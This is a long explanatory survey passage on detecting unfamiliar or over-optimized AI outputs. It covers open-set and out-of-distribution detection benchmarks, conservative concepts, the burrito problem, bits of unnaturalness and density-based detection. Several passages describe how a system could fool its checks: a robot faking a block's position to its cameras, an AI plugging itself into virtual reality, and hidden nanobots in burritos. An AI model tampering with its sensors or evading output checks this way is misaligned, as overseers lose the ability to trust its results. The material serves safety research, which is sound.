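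The paper argues that training lowers the energy of ordinary inputs. But the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so shifting every logit for an input by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't guarantee that unfamiliar inputs will have high energy, and the case for the score rests on experiments. Li and colleagues object more broadly that scores like these answer the wrong question. Energy is still used, partly because it requires no retraining. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on images of plant diseases, applies it directly to an existing classifier.

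### Benchmark results

Researchers usually build an open-set benchmark by splitting the classes of an existing dataset. *OpenOOD* (2022), a collection of such tests, includes one that trains a classifier on six of the ten handwritten digits and treats the other four as unknown. The result is the average over five different splits.

On benchmarks like this, a better ordinary classifier is usually a better open-set detector. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC on unknown ones. Across different kinds of network on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they did not. The researchers suggest that more accurate classifiers tend to have more reliable confidence, so low confidence is a better sign that something is wrong.

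The simplest detector, which uses softmax confidence, improved when its classifier was trained for longer and on more varied images. On CIFAR-10, with six known classes and four unknown, its AUROC rose from 67.7% to 90.1%, and using the maximum logit score instead raised it to 93.6%. One of the best specialized methods, after similar improvements to its training, differed from this baseline by only 0.03 points on average across six benchmarks. Much of the apparent progress in open-set methods could therefore have come from better classifiers.

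Vaze and colleagues also showed that the similarity of unknown classes to the known ones matters more than their number. They compared an easy and a hard set of 1,000 unknown ImageNet classes each, chosen by how closely related they were to the known classes. Openness was 18% for both sets, but the AUROC of the maximum logit score was 78.7% on the easy set and 72.8% on the hard one. When they increased the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000, which raises openness to 59%, performance fell by only about 0.6 points. For bird species, the AUROC dropped from 88.3% to 79.3% when the unknown species shared more features, such as bill shape, with known ones.

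Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection developed mostly separately, although their methods are interchangeable. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) tested methods from both fields on the same benchmarks. Energy and the maximum logit score were the most dependable ways to score an image. With ordinary training on small images, each averaged about 90.3% on open-set tests, compared with 88.9% for softmax confidence.

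The more striking result concerns outlier exposure, the technique from Hendrycks and colleagues that also trains the classifier on a varied set of outliers. These are AUROCs for the maximum logit score with and without it:

| Known and unknown images | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against six other image collections (average) | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| Six CIFAR-10 classes against the other four | 92.5% | 96.3% |
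| 20 TinyImageNet classes against 180 others | 81.3% | 80.2% |
| ImageNet against similar classes | 75.1% | 75.6% |
| Bird species against similar species | 79.3% | 73.8% |
| Aircraft models against similar models | 82.6% | 79.2% |

In the last three rows, the outliers were photographs of places. When the outliers came from a large collection of online photographs instead, the result for aircraft fell to 66.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the training outliers are to the unknown images in the test. In the small benchmarks, the outliers happened to resemble the test images closely, and detection got worse as the distance between the two grew. To use outlier exposure against over-optimized outputs, an operator would therefore need training outliers that resemble those outputs before knowing what the outputs look like.

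They also compared a handful of training methods and found that more accurate classifiers were better detectors on small datasets but worse ones on large datasets. This comparison is too small to overturn the earlier finding of a link between accuracy and detection, which was based on many networks, but an operator should not assume that every gain in accuracy will improve the detector.

### Vision-language models

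CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, changed what "unknown" means in this field. A user can give it a list of class names without any example images, and it measures how well an image matches each name. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers now count an image as unknown if it belongs to none of the classes the user has named. Whether the image comes from a new distribution is no longer a useful test, because CLIP has already trained on a vast range of images.

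A basic method applies softmax to the match scores between the image and the known names, and rejects the image if the highest probability is low. Other methods add names for things outside the known list. One picks words whose meanings are far from the known names, and another has a language model suggest them. In their survey, Miyai and colleagues found no paper on open-set recognition with models that match images to names at the leading conferences and journals by June 2024. Research on out-of-distribution detection had taken over the task, along with open-set recognition's practice of splitting a dataset's classes.

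A definition based on names works for finding bananas among tools, but it is less useful for checking an optimizer's output, because a screwdriver the size of a grain of sand still matches "screwdriver" better than any other tool's name. The survey describes a similar problem in factory inspection, where words alone are not enough to identify an upside-down metal nut as a defect. A method called WinCLIP+ therefore also compares each image with stored pictures of normal parts, which brings back the comparison with examples that names had replaced.

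For models that answer questions about images, researchers now also test whether a model declines to answer when none of the offered options is correct, when the options have nothing to do with the question, or when the question does not fit the image. LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM, two leading open models of the time, failed completely to withhold an answer, while GPT-4V did better. All three models are now old, and detecting unanswerable questions is a different problem from detecting strange outputs.

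### From photographs to molecules, text and plans

Apart from the fooling images, the unknowns in these benchmarks are mostly natural photographs of other kinds of things, rather than images produced by searching for a high score. An AUROC of 93.6% on CIFAR-10 therefore does not measure how well the detector would recognize an over-optimized screwdriver.

Wang and colleagues distinguish *semantic shift*, where the class itself is new, from *covariate shift*, where the class stays the same but other features change. For a car's camera system trained to recognize cars by day, a bicycle is a semantic shift and a car at night is a covariate shift. A tiny screwdriver is more like the car at night, since its label has not changed. A classifier trained to recognize screwdrivers of every size may have learned to ignore size, the feature that reveals the problem. In the researchers' tests on ImageNet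 classes, the maximum logit score's ability to detect covariate shift depended heavily on the kind of change. Its AUROC was 67.9% for photographs with added noise, blur and similar corruptions, but 86.7% for drawings and other artistic versions.

There is some evidence that softmax confidence works on text. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on movie reviews and got an AUROC of 95% for detecting reviews of other products. When they left five online discussion groups out of training, the AUROC for detecting posts from those groups was 75%. They also tested a program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text. The AUROC was 80% for words from tweets but 61% for words from blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. As with the birds, unfamiliar items are harder to detect when they resemble familiar ones, so an over-optimized text in an ordinary style could be difficult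 to catch.

Softmax confidence, energy and OpenMax all need known classes, which is the first obstacle to using them on molecules. A chemist could group existing drugs by the protein they bind to and train a classifier on those groups, but its features would reflect whatever separates the groups. If toxicity did not help to separate them, a toxic new molecule could look completely familiar. The distance part of OpenMax can work with a single class if other features replace the logits, but it then becomes a one-class method and shares the weaknesses of such methods.

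Open space risk applies to plans in principle, since a plan can also be far from every human-made example. In practice, someone has to define the distance between plans. The part-of-speech experiment judged one word at a time. A detector that judged a plan one step at a time would miss an unfamiliar plan made of familiar steps, such as one that rents computers, orders laboratory equipment and hires contractors a million times over.

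## The case for the check: concepts that admit only ordinary examples

Open-set methods reject items that resemble none of the known classes, so their results depend on how broad each class is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher who co-wrote the 2016 agenda, wants each class to be a *conservative concept*, a simple learned category that admits as few things as possible beyond ordinary examples without becoming a list of them.

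Yudkowsky explains the idea with numbers in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, a page from a website of explanatory articles that are now on the forum LessWrong. Someone has a category in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four rules fit these answers:

| Rule | New numbers it admits |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many, including −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹ |
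| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7, 11, 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | None |

A learner that prefers the simplest rule will choose "all odd numbers" and admit 9⁹⁹⁹, which is far larger than 19. The list of four numbers admits nothing new, so a system that used it could never make anything. Yudkowsky counts both rules that stop at 19 as conservative. But a rule's simplicity depends on the language it is written in. A reader of the companion Arbital page *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* objected that four examples are too few to justify using the definition of a prime.

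Other readers suggested that an ordinary classifier would be enough if its training penalized false positives heavily, perhaps 100 times as much as false negatives. But "all odd numbers" makes no errors on the seven training numbers, so even a very large penalty on errors would not count against it. Yudkowsky replied that the examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about, so the system should stay very close to the positive ones.

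### The burrito problem

The *burrito problem* is to get an advanced AI to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. Suppose the designers show the AI five burritos and five other things. If they rely on counterexamples to exclude poison, they have to think of every poison. An AI that has seen a burrito with botulinum toxin labeled as bad may still use ricin, and one that has seen both may use radioactive iodine.

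With a narrow boundary, the designers would not have to anticipate every poison. They would only have to supply burritos that have nothing wrong with them. None of the five good burritos contains botulinum toxin, ricin, radioactive iodine or a poison that nobody has invented yet, so a concept that fits closely around them could exclude all of these. The boundary must still leave room for a sixth good burrito, whose atoms will not be arranged exactly like those of the other five.

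Accepting a new burrito because it is more like the good examples than the bad ones can mean accepting a dangerous one. A commenter on *Communicating concepts in value learning* argued that this test would fail even with millions of examples of each. People or natural processes made all of them, so they cover only a thin slice of what a superhuman engineer could build. A burrito that hides one self-replicating nanobot would be closer to the good examples, because no bad example has a nanobot either and it matches the good ones in every other way. A reply questioned whether even a superintelligence would learn a feature for "safe to eat" from a million scans of burritos, and suggested letting it also observe what happens to people who eat them.

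Yudkowsky claims only modest benefits for conservatism. In another of his examples, an AI that learns its goal from smiling faces might fill the world with microscopic smiley faces. With a conservative concept, it might produce smiles only on the faces of people who feel pleasure, but do so by giving them heroin. Yudkowsky calls this closer to the intended goal. He offers conservatism as one component of a safe system and warns that a strong enough search might still find something dangerous inside the concept's boundary.

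### Causes and observations

An AI that learns about burritos through a camera receives only images. A narrow boundary around images of burritos would accept a good photograph of a burrito, or a poisoned burrito that looked exactly like a safe one. Yudkowsky therefore wants the boundary drawn around the causes of the images, as the AI's model of the world represents them. *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the example of a strawberry in front of a webcam. The teacher means that a strawberry caused the webcam image, but an AI that learned a concept of the pixels could achieve its goal by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of the webcam.

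This has happened with a simple robot. A commenter on Arbital recounted a story from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn, whose group had trained a robot to recognize when a block was in a slot and then to make that happen. The robot placed the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. As the commenter remembered it, the researchers fixed this by also giving the system the positions of the robot's joints.

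Taylor and colleagues think adding sensors is unlikely to be enough for a much more capable system, and they sketch another approach. Their printed picture and rock give the same readings as a real sandwich, but the readings would differ if the camera moved. If the system describes each state of the world with a few features that predict future observations well, the real and fake sandwiches should get different features. The system could then aim for a state whose features are close to those of a state known to contain a sandwich.

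A more capable system could defeat this by unplugging its sensors and connecting itself to a virtual reality that always shows a sandwich, so that every future observation would match. Taylor and colleagues suggest requiring the features to change slowly. Just before the system enters the virtual reality, it could still turn back and see that there is no sandwich, so its features should be far from the goal. If the features can only change slowly, they will still be far from the goal just after it enters. The idea still needs formal work and experiments, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge.

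A later proposal is to look for the cause of an output in the AI system's own reasoning. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a system that predicts observations showing a diamond still in its vault. The method would find why the system predicts this in cases without tampering, then test whether the same reason applies in a new case. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) took language models trained to behave both normally and abnormally, and tested detectors that use the models' internal features. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks.

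### Conservative plans

The same idea applies to how a system makes a burrito. A *conservative plan* resembles plans that people have already approved, or the usual way of producing the result. The system would buy ingredients and cook them, even if it could build a nanomachine to assemble the burrito. Yudkowsky also imagines an AI that watches human players run around in a video game and then has to move a box across a room. The plan is conservative if the AI's character can fly but walks because the players did.

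Conservative planning could also back up other safeguards. Suppose a system is assigned to paint cars pink, and a loophole in its limit on side effects allows it to turn all available matter into pink cars. That plan would need steps nobody has ever taken, such as dismantling stars for materials, so a conservative planner would not carry out those steps automatically.

Sometimes an unusual plan will be better. If the nanomachine had the fewest side effects, the system could propose it, flag that step as unusual and wait for a person to approve it. This variant keeps unusual solutions available, but the flag helps little if the reviewer cannot tell a safe nanomachine from a dangerous one.

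Yudkowsky returned to conservatism in a 2022 list of design principles, written for a work of fiction and reposted as *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. If an ordinary banana will solve a problem, the system should not engineer a special one. It should choose an unsurprising solution but not the least surprising one, because the most ordinary solution may be strange in other ways, like the gray image at the center of a distribution of static. The list also separates safety questions from the search for a plan. One component searches, and another answers yes or no to questions such as whether the plan has long-range effects. The answer can set off a warning, but the first component does not use it to choose plans.

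### A judge in place of a boundary

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that conservative concepts needed separate work. To Christiano (2016), it seemed hopeless to rely on an AI to extend "burrito" to new cases as people intend. The alternative was to define a burrito as whatever a reliable judge would call one given enough time. A system that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" would then earn high reward by making only things that fit it, so it would learn to be conservative without anyone designing a special kind of concept.

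Yudkowsky replied that this assumes a tamper-proof judge that knows about every poison. He thought generalizing narrowly from sample burritos looked much simpler than defining an ideal standard for burritos. Christiano thought the judge might need to be only somewhat more capable than the system it was judging. If it evaluated 1% of cases, it could use 50 times as much computing power on each as the system had and still increase total computation by only half. It could also inspect the system's computations and judge the steps of a plan before the system took them.

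The disagreement depends on how hard it is to judge an output compared with making it. If judging is only slightly harder, the judge can supply the caution. But if judging safely requires knowing about hazards that no one has identified, a narrow boundary around ordinary examples has an advantage, because it can exclude a poison without any knowledge of poisons.

Another exchange on Arbital considered a system that maximizes the probability that something is a burrito. If the good examples are fresh and the bad ones stale, the system may remove every trace of staleness and keep going in the same direction, well past any burrito that people have made. Considering many hypotheses about what makes a good burrito might prevent this if one of them is that a burrito can be too fresh, but the person who gave the example saw no guarantee that it would.

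### Bits of unnaturalness

In a 2015 post, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Jessica Taylor, the agenda's first author, proposed a mathematical way to stay close to ordinary examples. Her example involves a nanofactory and files that record the position of every atom in some training burritos. From these files, the system learns a "natural" distribution b over possible burritos, only some of which the factory may be able to print. Sampling from b and keeping only printable burritos can be unsafe, because b gives every configuration at least a tiny probability. If the only printable burritos contained microscopic hostile machines, the system would be certain to print one.

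Taylor therefore measures how far the system's output distribution, f, departs from the natural one:

k = log₂ maxₓ f(x)/b(x)

The number k is the *bits of unnaturalness*. If one natural burrito in 1,024 is printable, sampling only the printable ones makes each 1,024 times as likely as before, so k is 10.

A limit on k also limits the expected harm. Let c(x) be the cost of burrito x, which is never negative. By the definition of k, f(x) is at most 2ᵏ b(x) for every x, so

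E_f[c] = Σ f(x) c(x) ≤ 2ᵏ Σ b(x) c(x) = 2ᵏ E_b[c].

The expected cost is at most 2ᵏ times that of a natural burrito. This holds for any such cost function, so nobody has to list the hazards in advance. Suppose one natural burrito in a million is deadly. At 10 bits (k = 10), the risk is at most 1,024 in a million, or about one in a thousand. At 20 bits, the bound is slightly more than 100%, so it gives no protection.

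The bound applies to the process that generates the burritos, but a detector examines only one burrito. Suppose a system always prints the same ordinary-looking burrito, whose exact arrangement of atoms has a natural probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The process has 1,000 bits of unnaturalness because it always produces that one arrangement. A detector would still have no reason to flag the burrito, since every ordinary burrito is extremely improbable in its exact details, and there is no way to tell from the burrito alone why the process selected that arrangement.

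Scoring each burrito by its natural probability would not help. A reply to Taylor's post explains that most of the information in a burrito describes the random arrangement of its atoms, so the most probable burritos are small, cold and crystalline.

*Conservative classifiers*, which Taylor wrote in 2016, derives a rule for single items, though the rule still requires knowledge of where they come from. The system uses its own judgment on item x with probability

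min(1, d × p_train(x) / p_test(x))

and otherwise asks a human. Here p_train(x) is the item's probability in the training data, p_test(x) is the probability the system gives it as the next item, and d is a limit on risk. If using the classifier costs at most 1 on average for training items, its expected cost on the next item is at most d. With d = 10, the system would use its own judgment only 1% of the time on an item 1,000 times as probable in the new data as in the training data.

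To apply this rule to a strong optimizer, an operator would need to know the probability of each of its outputs. Taylor's analysis also assumes that the decision on one item does not affect which items come later. An operator who rejects a design and asks for another breaks that assumption. In practice, irrelevant details can also cause rejections. If the data include timestamps, every new item has a later timestamp than any training item, so the system will reject almost everything.

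Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) use a batch of unlabeled test items, so they don't need to know the test distribution. For rules of limited complexity, their method guarantees a low error rate even if an adversary chose the batch, but even a low rate may be too high when a single mistake could be catastrophic.

### Paralysis, butterfly effects and many burritos

The first of several problems Taylor identifies with the measure is paralysis, since any new way of making burritos will produce some that the old ways rarely did. Suppose natural burritos vary in 100 harmless details, each with two equally likely versions, and the factory can make only one version of each. That alone adds 100 bits of unnaturalness, which raises the limit on expected cost by a factor of about 10³⁰. Taylor knew of no clear way to decide which differences are safe.

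Butterfly effects cause trouble even when k is small. Making one burrito could conceivably change the course of history for the worse, so even a natural burrito has a very high expected harm. Normally, an equally large chance of a good effect balances this. But one bit is enough to eliminate half of all burritos, and a system that could predict the effects might eliminate exactly the half with good ones. The bound would still hold, but it would be a small multiple of that very high expected harm.

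Unnaturalness also adds up over many burritos, so a batch of 20 independent burritos at one bit each has 20 bits. This matters little for a hazard in a single burrito, such as poison. If one natural burrito in a million is deadly, each of the 20 has a risk of at most two in a million, and the whole batch has a risk of at most 40 in a million. But a hazard can also lie in the combination. In Taylor's example, someone could recover a dangerous message by studying many burritos from the same distribution. One possible remedy is to limit the unnaturalness of both the distribution and the process that chooses it.

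Armstrong (2017), in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, adds the problem of biased examples. Suppose a burst of cosmic rays has raised the level of radioactive carbon in food, and the system learns that all burritos have this higher level. By the time it starts cooking, the level has fallen, so no ordinary burrito matches what it learned. If scraps of tin foil sometimes got into the training burritos, the system has also learned to accept some metal. It might then fill its burritos with nanomachines that filter out ordinary carbon, which restores the higher proportion of radioactive carbon, so the system classes the burritos as more natural.

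Taylor answered that burritos full of nanomachines would still be very unnatural. Armstrong agreed but pointed out that the system had ruled out normal ones completely. He also conceded that a better example might exist. With a strict limit on k, the system would refuse to make either kind. The danger arises if the operator instead tells it to choose the least unnatural burrito available.

### Penalizing volume

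Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, tried to build conservatism into a classifier's training in *Open category classification* (2018). To keep the known classes from spreading into open space, Turner's classifier has an extra class, "unknown", and minimizes

classification error + complexity penalty + volume penalty.

The volume penalty grows with the share of the input space that the known classes occupy. It pushes the boundary inward, while the complexity penalty discourages a contorted shape that encloses only the training examples. If many new examples fall outside the boundary, their errors eventually outweigh the volume penalty and the boundary expands. A commenter noted that the two penalties must be added, because if they were multiplied, a classifier that labeled everything unknown would have zero volume and therefore zero total penalty.

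The volume is hard to measure. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible color images of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, so no computer can check them all. Random sampling does not help much, because almost every random image looks like static. Sampling would reveal a class that covered a large part of the space, but not one that was a trillion times too big.

It is easy to calculate what fraction of possible inputs a decision tree accepts, because the tree classifies each input by applying a series of simple tests. If a tree accepts a single gray pixel when its brightness is between 64 and 127, on a scale from 0 to 255, it accepts exactly a quarter of the possible inputs. Larger trees require only a similar count at each endpoint. This method doesn't work for neural networks, and a tree that imitates a network may not do so accurately enough.

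Turner's preferred approximation first compresses images into a short list of numbers with a variational autoencoder, which produces a smooth space of compressed images. It then probes that space for the outer surface of each class. In high dimensions, almost all of a shape's volume is near its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, for example, the outermost 5% of the radius contains more than 99% of the volume. But the number of probes still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the compressed space needs enough room for unknown images to land away from known ones. A participant in the discussion of an earlier post, *Ambiguity detection*, said that a volume penalty limits size only in the dimensions that someone has specified.

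Turner suggested first comparing the method with an ordinary classifier in a space small enough to count every input, but reported no experiment. The method therefore remains an idea for training a conservative concept, without evidence that the trained concept would exclude an optimizer's strange outputs.

### The 2016 agenda's verdicts on existing techniques

Taylor and colleagues considered whether existing techniques could produce a conservative concept. If a system makes whatever a classifier most confidently calls a screwdriver, it again produces edge cases such as the tiny one. Adversarial training adds such cases to the training data, but people must label them correctly, which may be hard for weird objects. Even with many correct labels, the resulting models have other adversarial examples. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behavior, has much the same problem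 if the system then maximizes the inferred goal.

Generative adversarial models came closer to what the researchers wanted. One network makes objects that resemble the positive examples, and another is trained to tell them from the real ones. But spotting a difference may be much easier than removing it. If the system doesn't have the exact shade of paint used on the training screwdrivers, the second network can reject every screwdriver the system makes, however good.

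Dimensionality reduction could deal with the paint by comparing objects only on their important features. A generative model would then make new screwdrivers that match the examples on those features but can differ on others. But an autoencoder trained to find the features may have its own adversarial examples, which are weird objects that it maps to the same features as a normal screwdriver. Taylor and colleagues thought that good anomaly detection might help here, and proposed building a system that combines these methods to find out where it fails.

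They also suggested defining a conservative concept as the set of cases that are unambiguously positive. Suppose that in the numbers example a system considers three rules plausible: odd numbers, odd numbers from 3 to 19, and primes from 3 to 19. All three include 7, 11 and 17, so the system could use these freely. It would ask about 9, which is odd but not prime. The result depends on which rules the system considers plausible. If these also included the rule that only 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong, it would have to ask about every new number.

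Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether conservative concepts are a natural kind. Many boundaries are "neither maximally small nor maximally simple", and people's intuitions about which of them are sensible may not follow from a single principle. If they don't, a designer would have to decide separately for screwdrivers, burritos and molecules how much variation to allow, and in which features.

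## The objection that unfamiliarity is the wrong thing to measure

A narrow boundary around ordinary burritos helps only if the detector enforcing it measures the right thing, and Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors do not. An operator wants to know whether an item comes from a different distribution than the training data. Feature-based detectors instead measure whether the item's internal features are far from those of the training examples, and uncertainty-based detectors measure whether a classifier is unsure of its label. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently call an airplane a cat if the airplane has the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

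### Features a classifier had no reason to learn

Li and colleagues trained a network to sort photographs into airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then tested it on photographs of dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance on those features detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

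To find out how much a better distance measure could help, the researchers built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of four ImageNet networks to separate ordinary images from unfamiliar ones. It was given labeled examples of both, which no real detector has. Even so, it could not separate the two cleanly on the harder collections of unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. That is a little too strong, because a linear classifier can draw only a flat boundary and a curved one might do better. But a real detector would have to find that boundary without unfamiliar images to train on. Larger models reduce the error slowly. With a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, it was still over 5% on the hardest collection.

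Another part of the error came from irrelevant features. The researchers reduced the features to their main directions of variation, calculated from ordinary and unfamiliar images together, and kept the number of directions that gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the choice did not transfer. For one network, the 32 directions that helped most with one collection made detection worse on two others. Similarly, an operator who knew that bad screwdrivers were always the wrong size could compare screwdrivers by size alone, but would then hardly need a general measure of unfamiliarity.

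A classifier can be unsure about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the classifier's confidence is low. When Li and colleagues used confidence to distinguish these photographs from unfamiliar images, the AUROC was only about 60%. Pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the known classes, got about as much confidence as ordinary photographs. The problem also affects text. One language model judged with 96.3% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another. At a threshold that accepted 95% of its usual items, it also accepted more than 95% of the items from a different dataset, so it did about as well as flagging 5% of everything at random.

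As with outlier exposure, adding an "anything else" class to the classifier helps only if its examples resemble what turns up later. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It handled bottles and cans well but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

Detection is still possible. Dogs and trucks are easy to tell apart, and even detectors that measure the wrong thing get AUROCs above 90% on some benchmarks, because items from elsewhere often have distant features or uncertain labels. But these experiments give an operator no way to recognize the exceptions without examples of them.

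### Why density does not settle the matter

Generative models do not reliably avoid the problem, even though they learn the distribution of ordinary items instead of the differences between classes. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested models of that time in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained one on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured how many bits per pixel value it needed to encode new images. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The model needed 3.46 bits for new CIFAR-10 photographs but only 2.39 for pictures of house numbers, a kind of image absent from its training data. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits, and the model's density was typically around 2³³⁰⁰ times higher for a house number than for a new CIFAR-10 photograph.

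Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect, in a simplified model, to the means and variances of the two datasets. The gray image at the center of a distribution of static is a related case. Li and colleagues found the same problem in a more recent model, a diffusion transformer.

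Even a perfect model of ordinary items would supply only part of what a detector needs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item x came from some other source are

P(other | x) / P(ordinary | x) = [p(x | other) / p(x | ordinary)] × [P(other) / P(ordinary)]

The model gives p(x | ordinary) but no information about the other three quantities on the right. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ordinary items that follow a bell curve centered on 0 and foreign items that follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the correct density flags extreme values on both sides and has an AUROC of about 85.5%. If a model wrongly puts the center of the ordinary items far below zero, its density falls steadily as x rises. This model describes the data very badly, but its AUROC is about 92.1% because it flags high values, which happen to be where the foreign items tend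 to lie.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, add that density depends on how someone chooses to describe the items. Suppose a workshop makes wooden cubes with sides of 1 to 3 cm, and the density of each side length is proportional to the length. A 3 cm cube then has three times the density of a 1 cm cube. Now describe the same cubes by volume. A change of coordinates f divides each density by the amount that f stretches the scale at that point:

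p_new(f(s)) = p_old(s) / |f′(s)|

For volume, f(s) = s³ and f′(s) = 3s², so the probability density of the 3 cm cube falls by a factor of 27 and that of the 1 cm cube by a factor of 3. The 1 cm cube now has three times the density of the 3 cm cube, which reverses their ranking even though the cubes themselves haven't changed.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a reversible change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of items by density. If the original density is positive everywhere on its range, such a change can make the new density equal any continuous score that stays above some positive minimum. When each item has two or more measurements, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of an ordinary item and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Tests for typical densities instead of high ones have the same weakness.

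Engineers rarely choose coordinates either to fool a detector or to suit one. In an example from the paper, about one pixel in 1,000 is white and nearly all the others are shades of black. People would pick out the white pixels as odd, but a density-based detector would not, because the blacks are spread over a volume of color space 1,000 times as large and so have the same density as the white. The detector flags only one dark gray that people would hardly notice.

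The ratio of two densities does not have this problem, because a change of coordinates divides both by the same amount. However, the second density has to describe the anomalies, so the operator must guess how they are distributed. Checking whether an output falls outside the density's support also avoids the problem, since no smooth, reversible change of coordinates can make a zero density positive. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that even slight Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere, so the operator has to decide which regions have negligible probability. The answer depends on how someone has divided up the space.

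### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any algorithm could learn to detect foreign items from ordinary examples alone. Their longer treatment, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), starts with a family of possible rules and a set of situations, each of which combines an ordinary distribution with a foreign one. Detection is learnable if one algorithm A, given a sample S of n ordinary examples, satisfies

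E[R(A(S)) − inf R(h)] ≤ ε(n)

in every situation, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. R is a rule's average loss on a mixture of ordinary and foreign items, and inf R(h) is the lowest loss that rules in the family can approach.

If the set includes every possible situation, detection is not learnable, because ordinary and foreign items can overlap. Suppose an item is twice as common among foreign items as among ordinary ones. A rule that minimizes errors should accept it if 10% of all items are foreign and reject it if 50% are. The ordinary examples look the same in both cases, so no algorithm can learn from them which decision is right.

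Detection may not be learnable even when ordinary and foreign items do not overlap. A family of rules with limited flexibility may contain none that accepts exactly the ordinary items, so each rule must either reject some of them or accept other points nearby. Ordinary examples do not show whether foreign items occur at those points. For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but it is so large that the theorem is of little use in predicting how well a detector can learn from 10,000 examples.

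The results are better when there are only finitely many possible ordinary distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when the family meets a *compatibility condition*. For each ordinary distribution, a single rule must be nearly as good as possible both at accepting ordinary items and at rejecting items from every foreign distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues think this can hold for images that differ clearly in both content and style, and conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

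Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a less pessimistic conclusion by no longer requiring one rate of improvement to hold across all situations. Under this relaxed definition of learnability, several of the negative results become positive. This helps explain why detectors often work in practice, but an operator may not know whether the examples collected so far are enough.

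An operator of a strong optimizer would have to know something about its bad outputs in advance to rely on the compatibility condition. If a poisoned burrito can have the same recorded measurements as a safe one, the two distributions overlap, and more examples of safe burritos will not help distinguish them.

### Bad outputs that look ordinary, good outputs that look strange

Even a detector that recognized every foreign item could make mistakes that matter to the operator, accepting harmful outputs that look ordinary and flagging good ones that look strange.

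Mathematics has examples of both, because a computer can check a proof regardless of its style. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, explains that a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a program can verify each one. In autumn 2026, Axiom Math produced a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is spread over many papers, and found 96 errors in 47 of them. The errors were minor and correctable, but they had survived in ordinary mathematical prose by human experts, and comparing that prose with other human proofs would have given no reason to flag it.

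A good output can look strange, as in the March 2016 Go match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unusual that commentators suspected a mistake. One of its networks, trained to predict human moves, put the chance of a person playing there at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo played the move because its search rated it highly, and it won the game. The network was in effect a familiarity detector, and an operator who used it to filter out strange moves would have discarded this move.

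OpenAI reports a similar case in geometry. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on square grids gave the most pairs of points exactly one unit apart. A general-purpose AI model found a better construction. A detector trained on the known arrangements could easily have flagged it as unfamiliar, but outside mathematicians accepted it after checking the proof.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Yang Liang (2026), reporting for the Chinese news site DoNews, describes the key step as constructing a new auxiliary equation. A day after finding the proof, OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language for formal proofs, so people could rely on the result before they understood it. OpenAI's announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, describes the manuscripts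 as "a form of raw research data" and invites experts to help interpret them.

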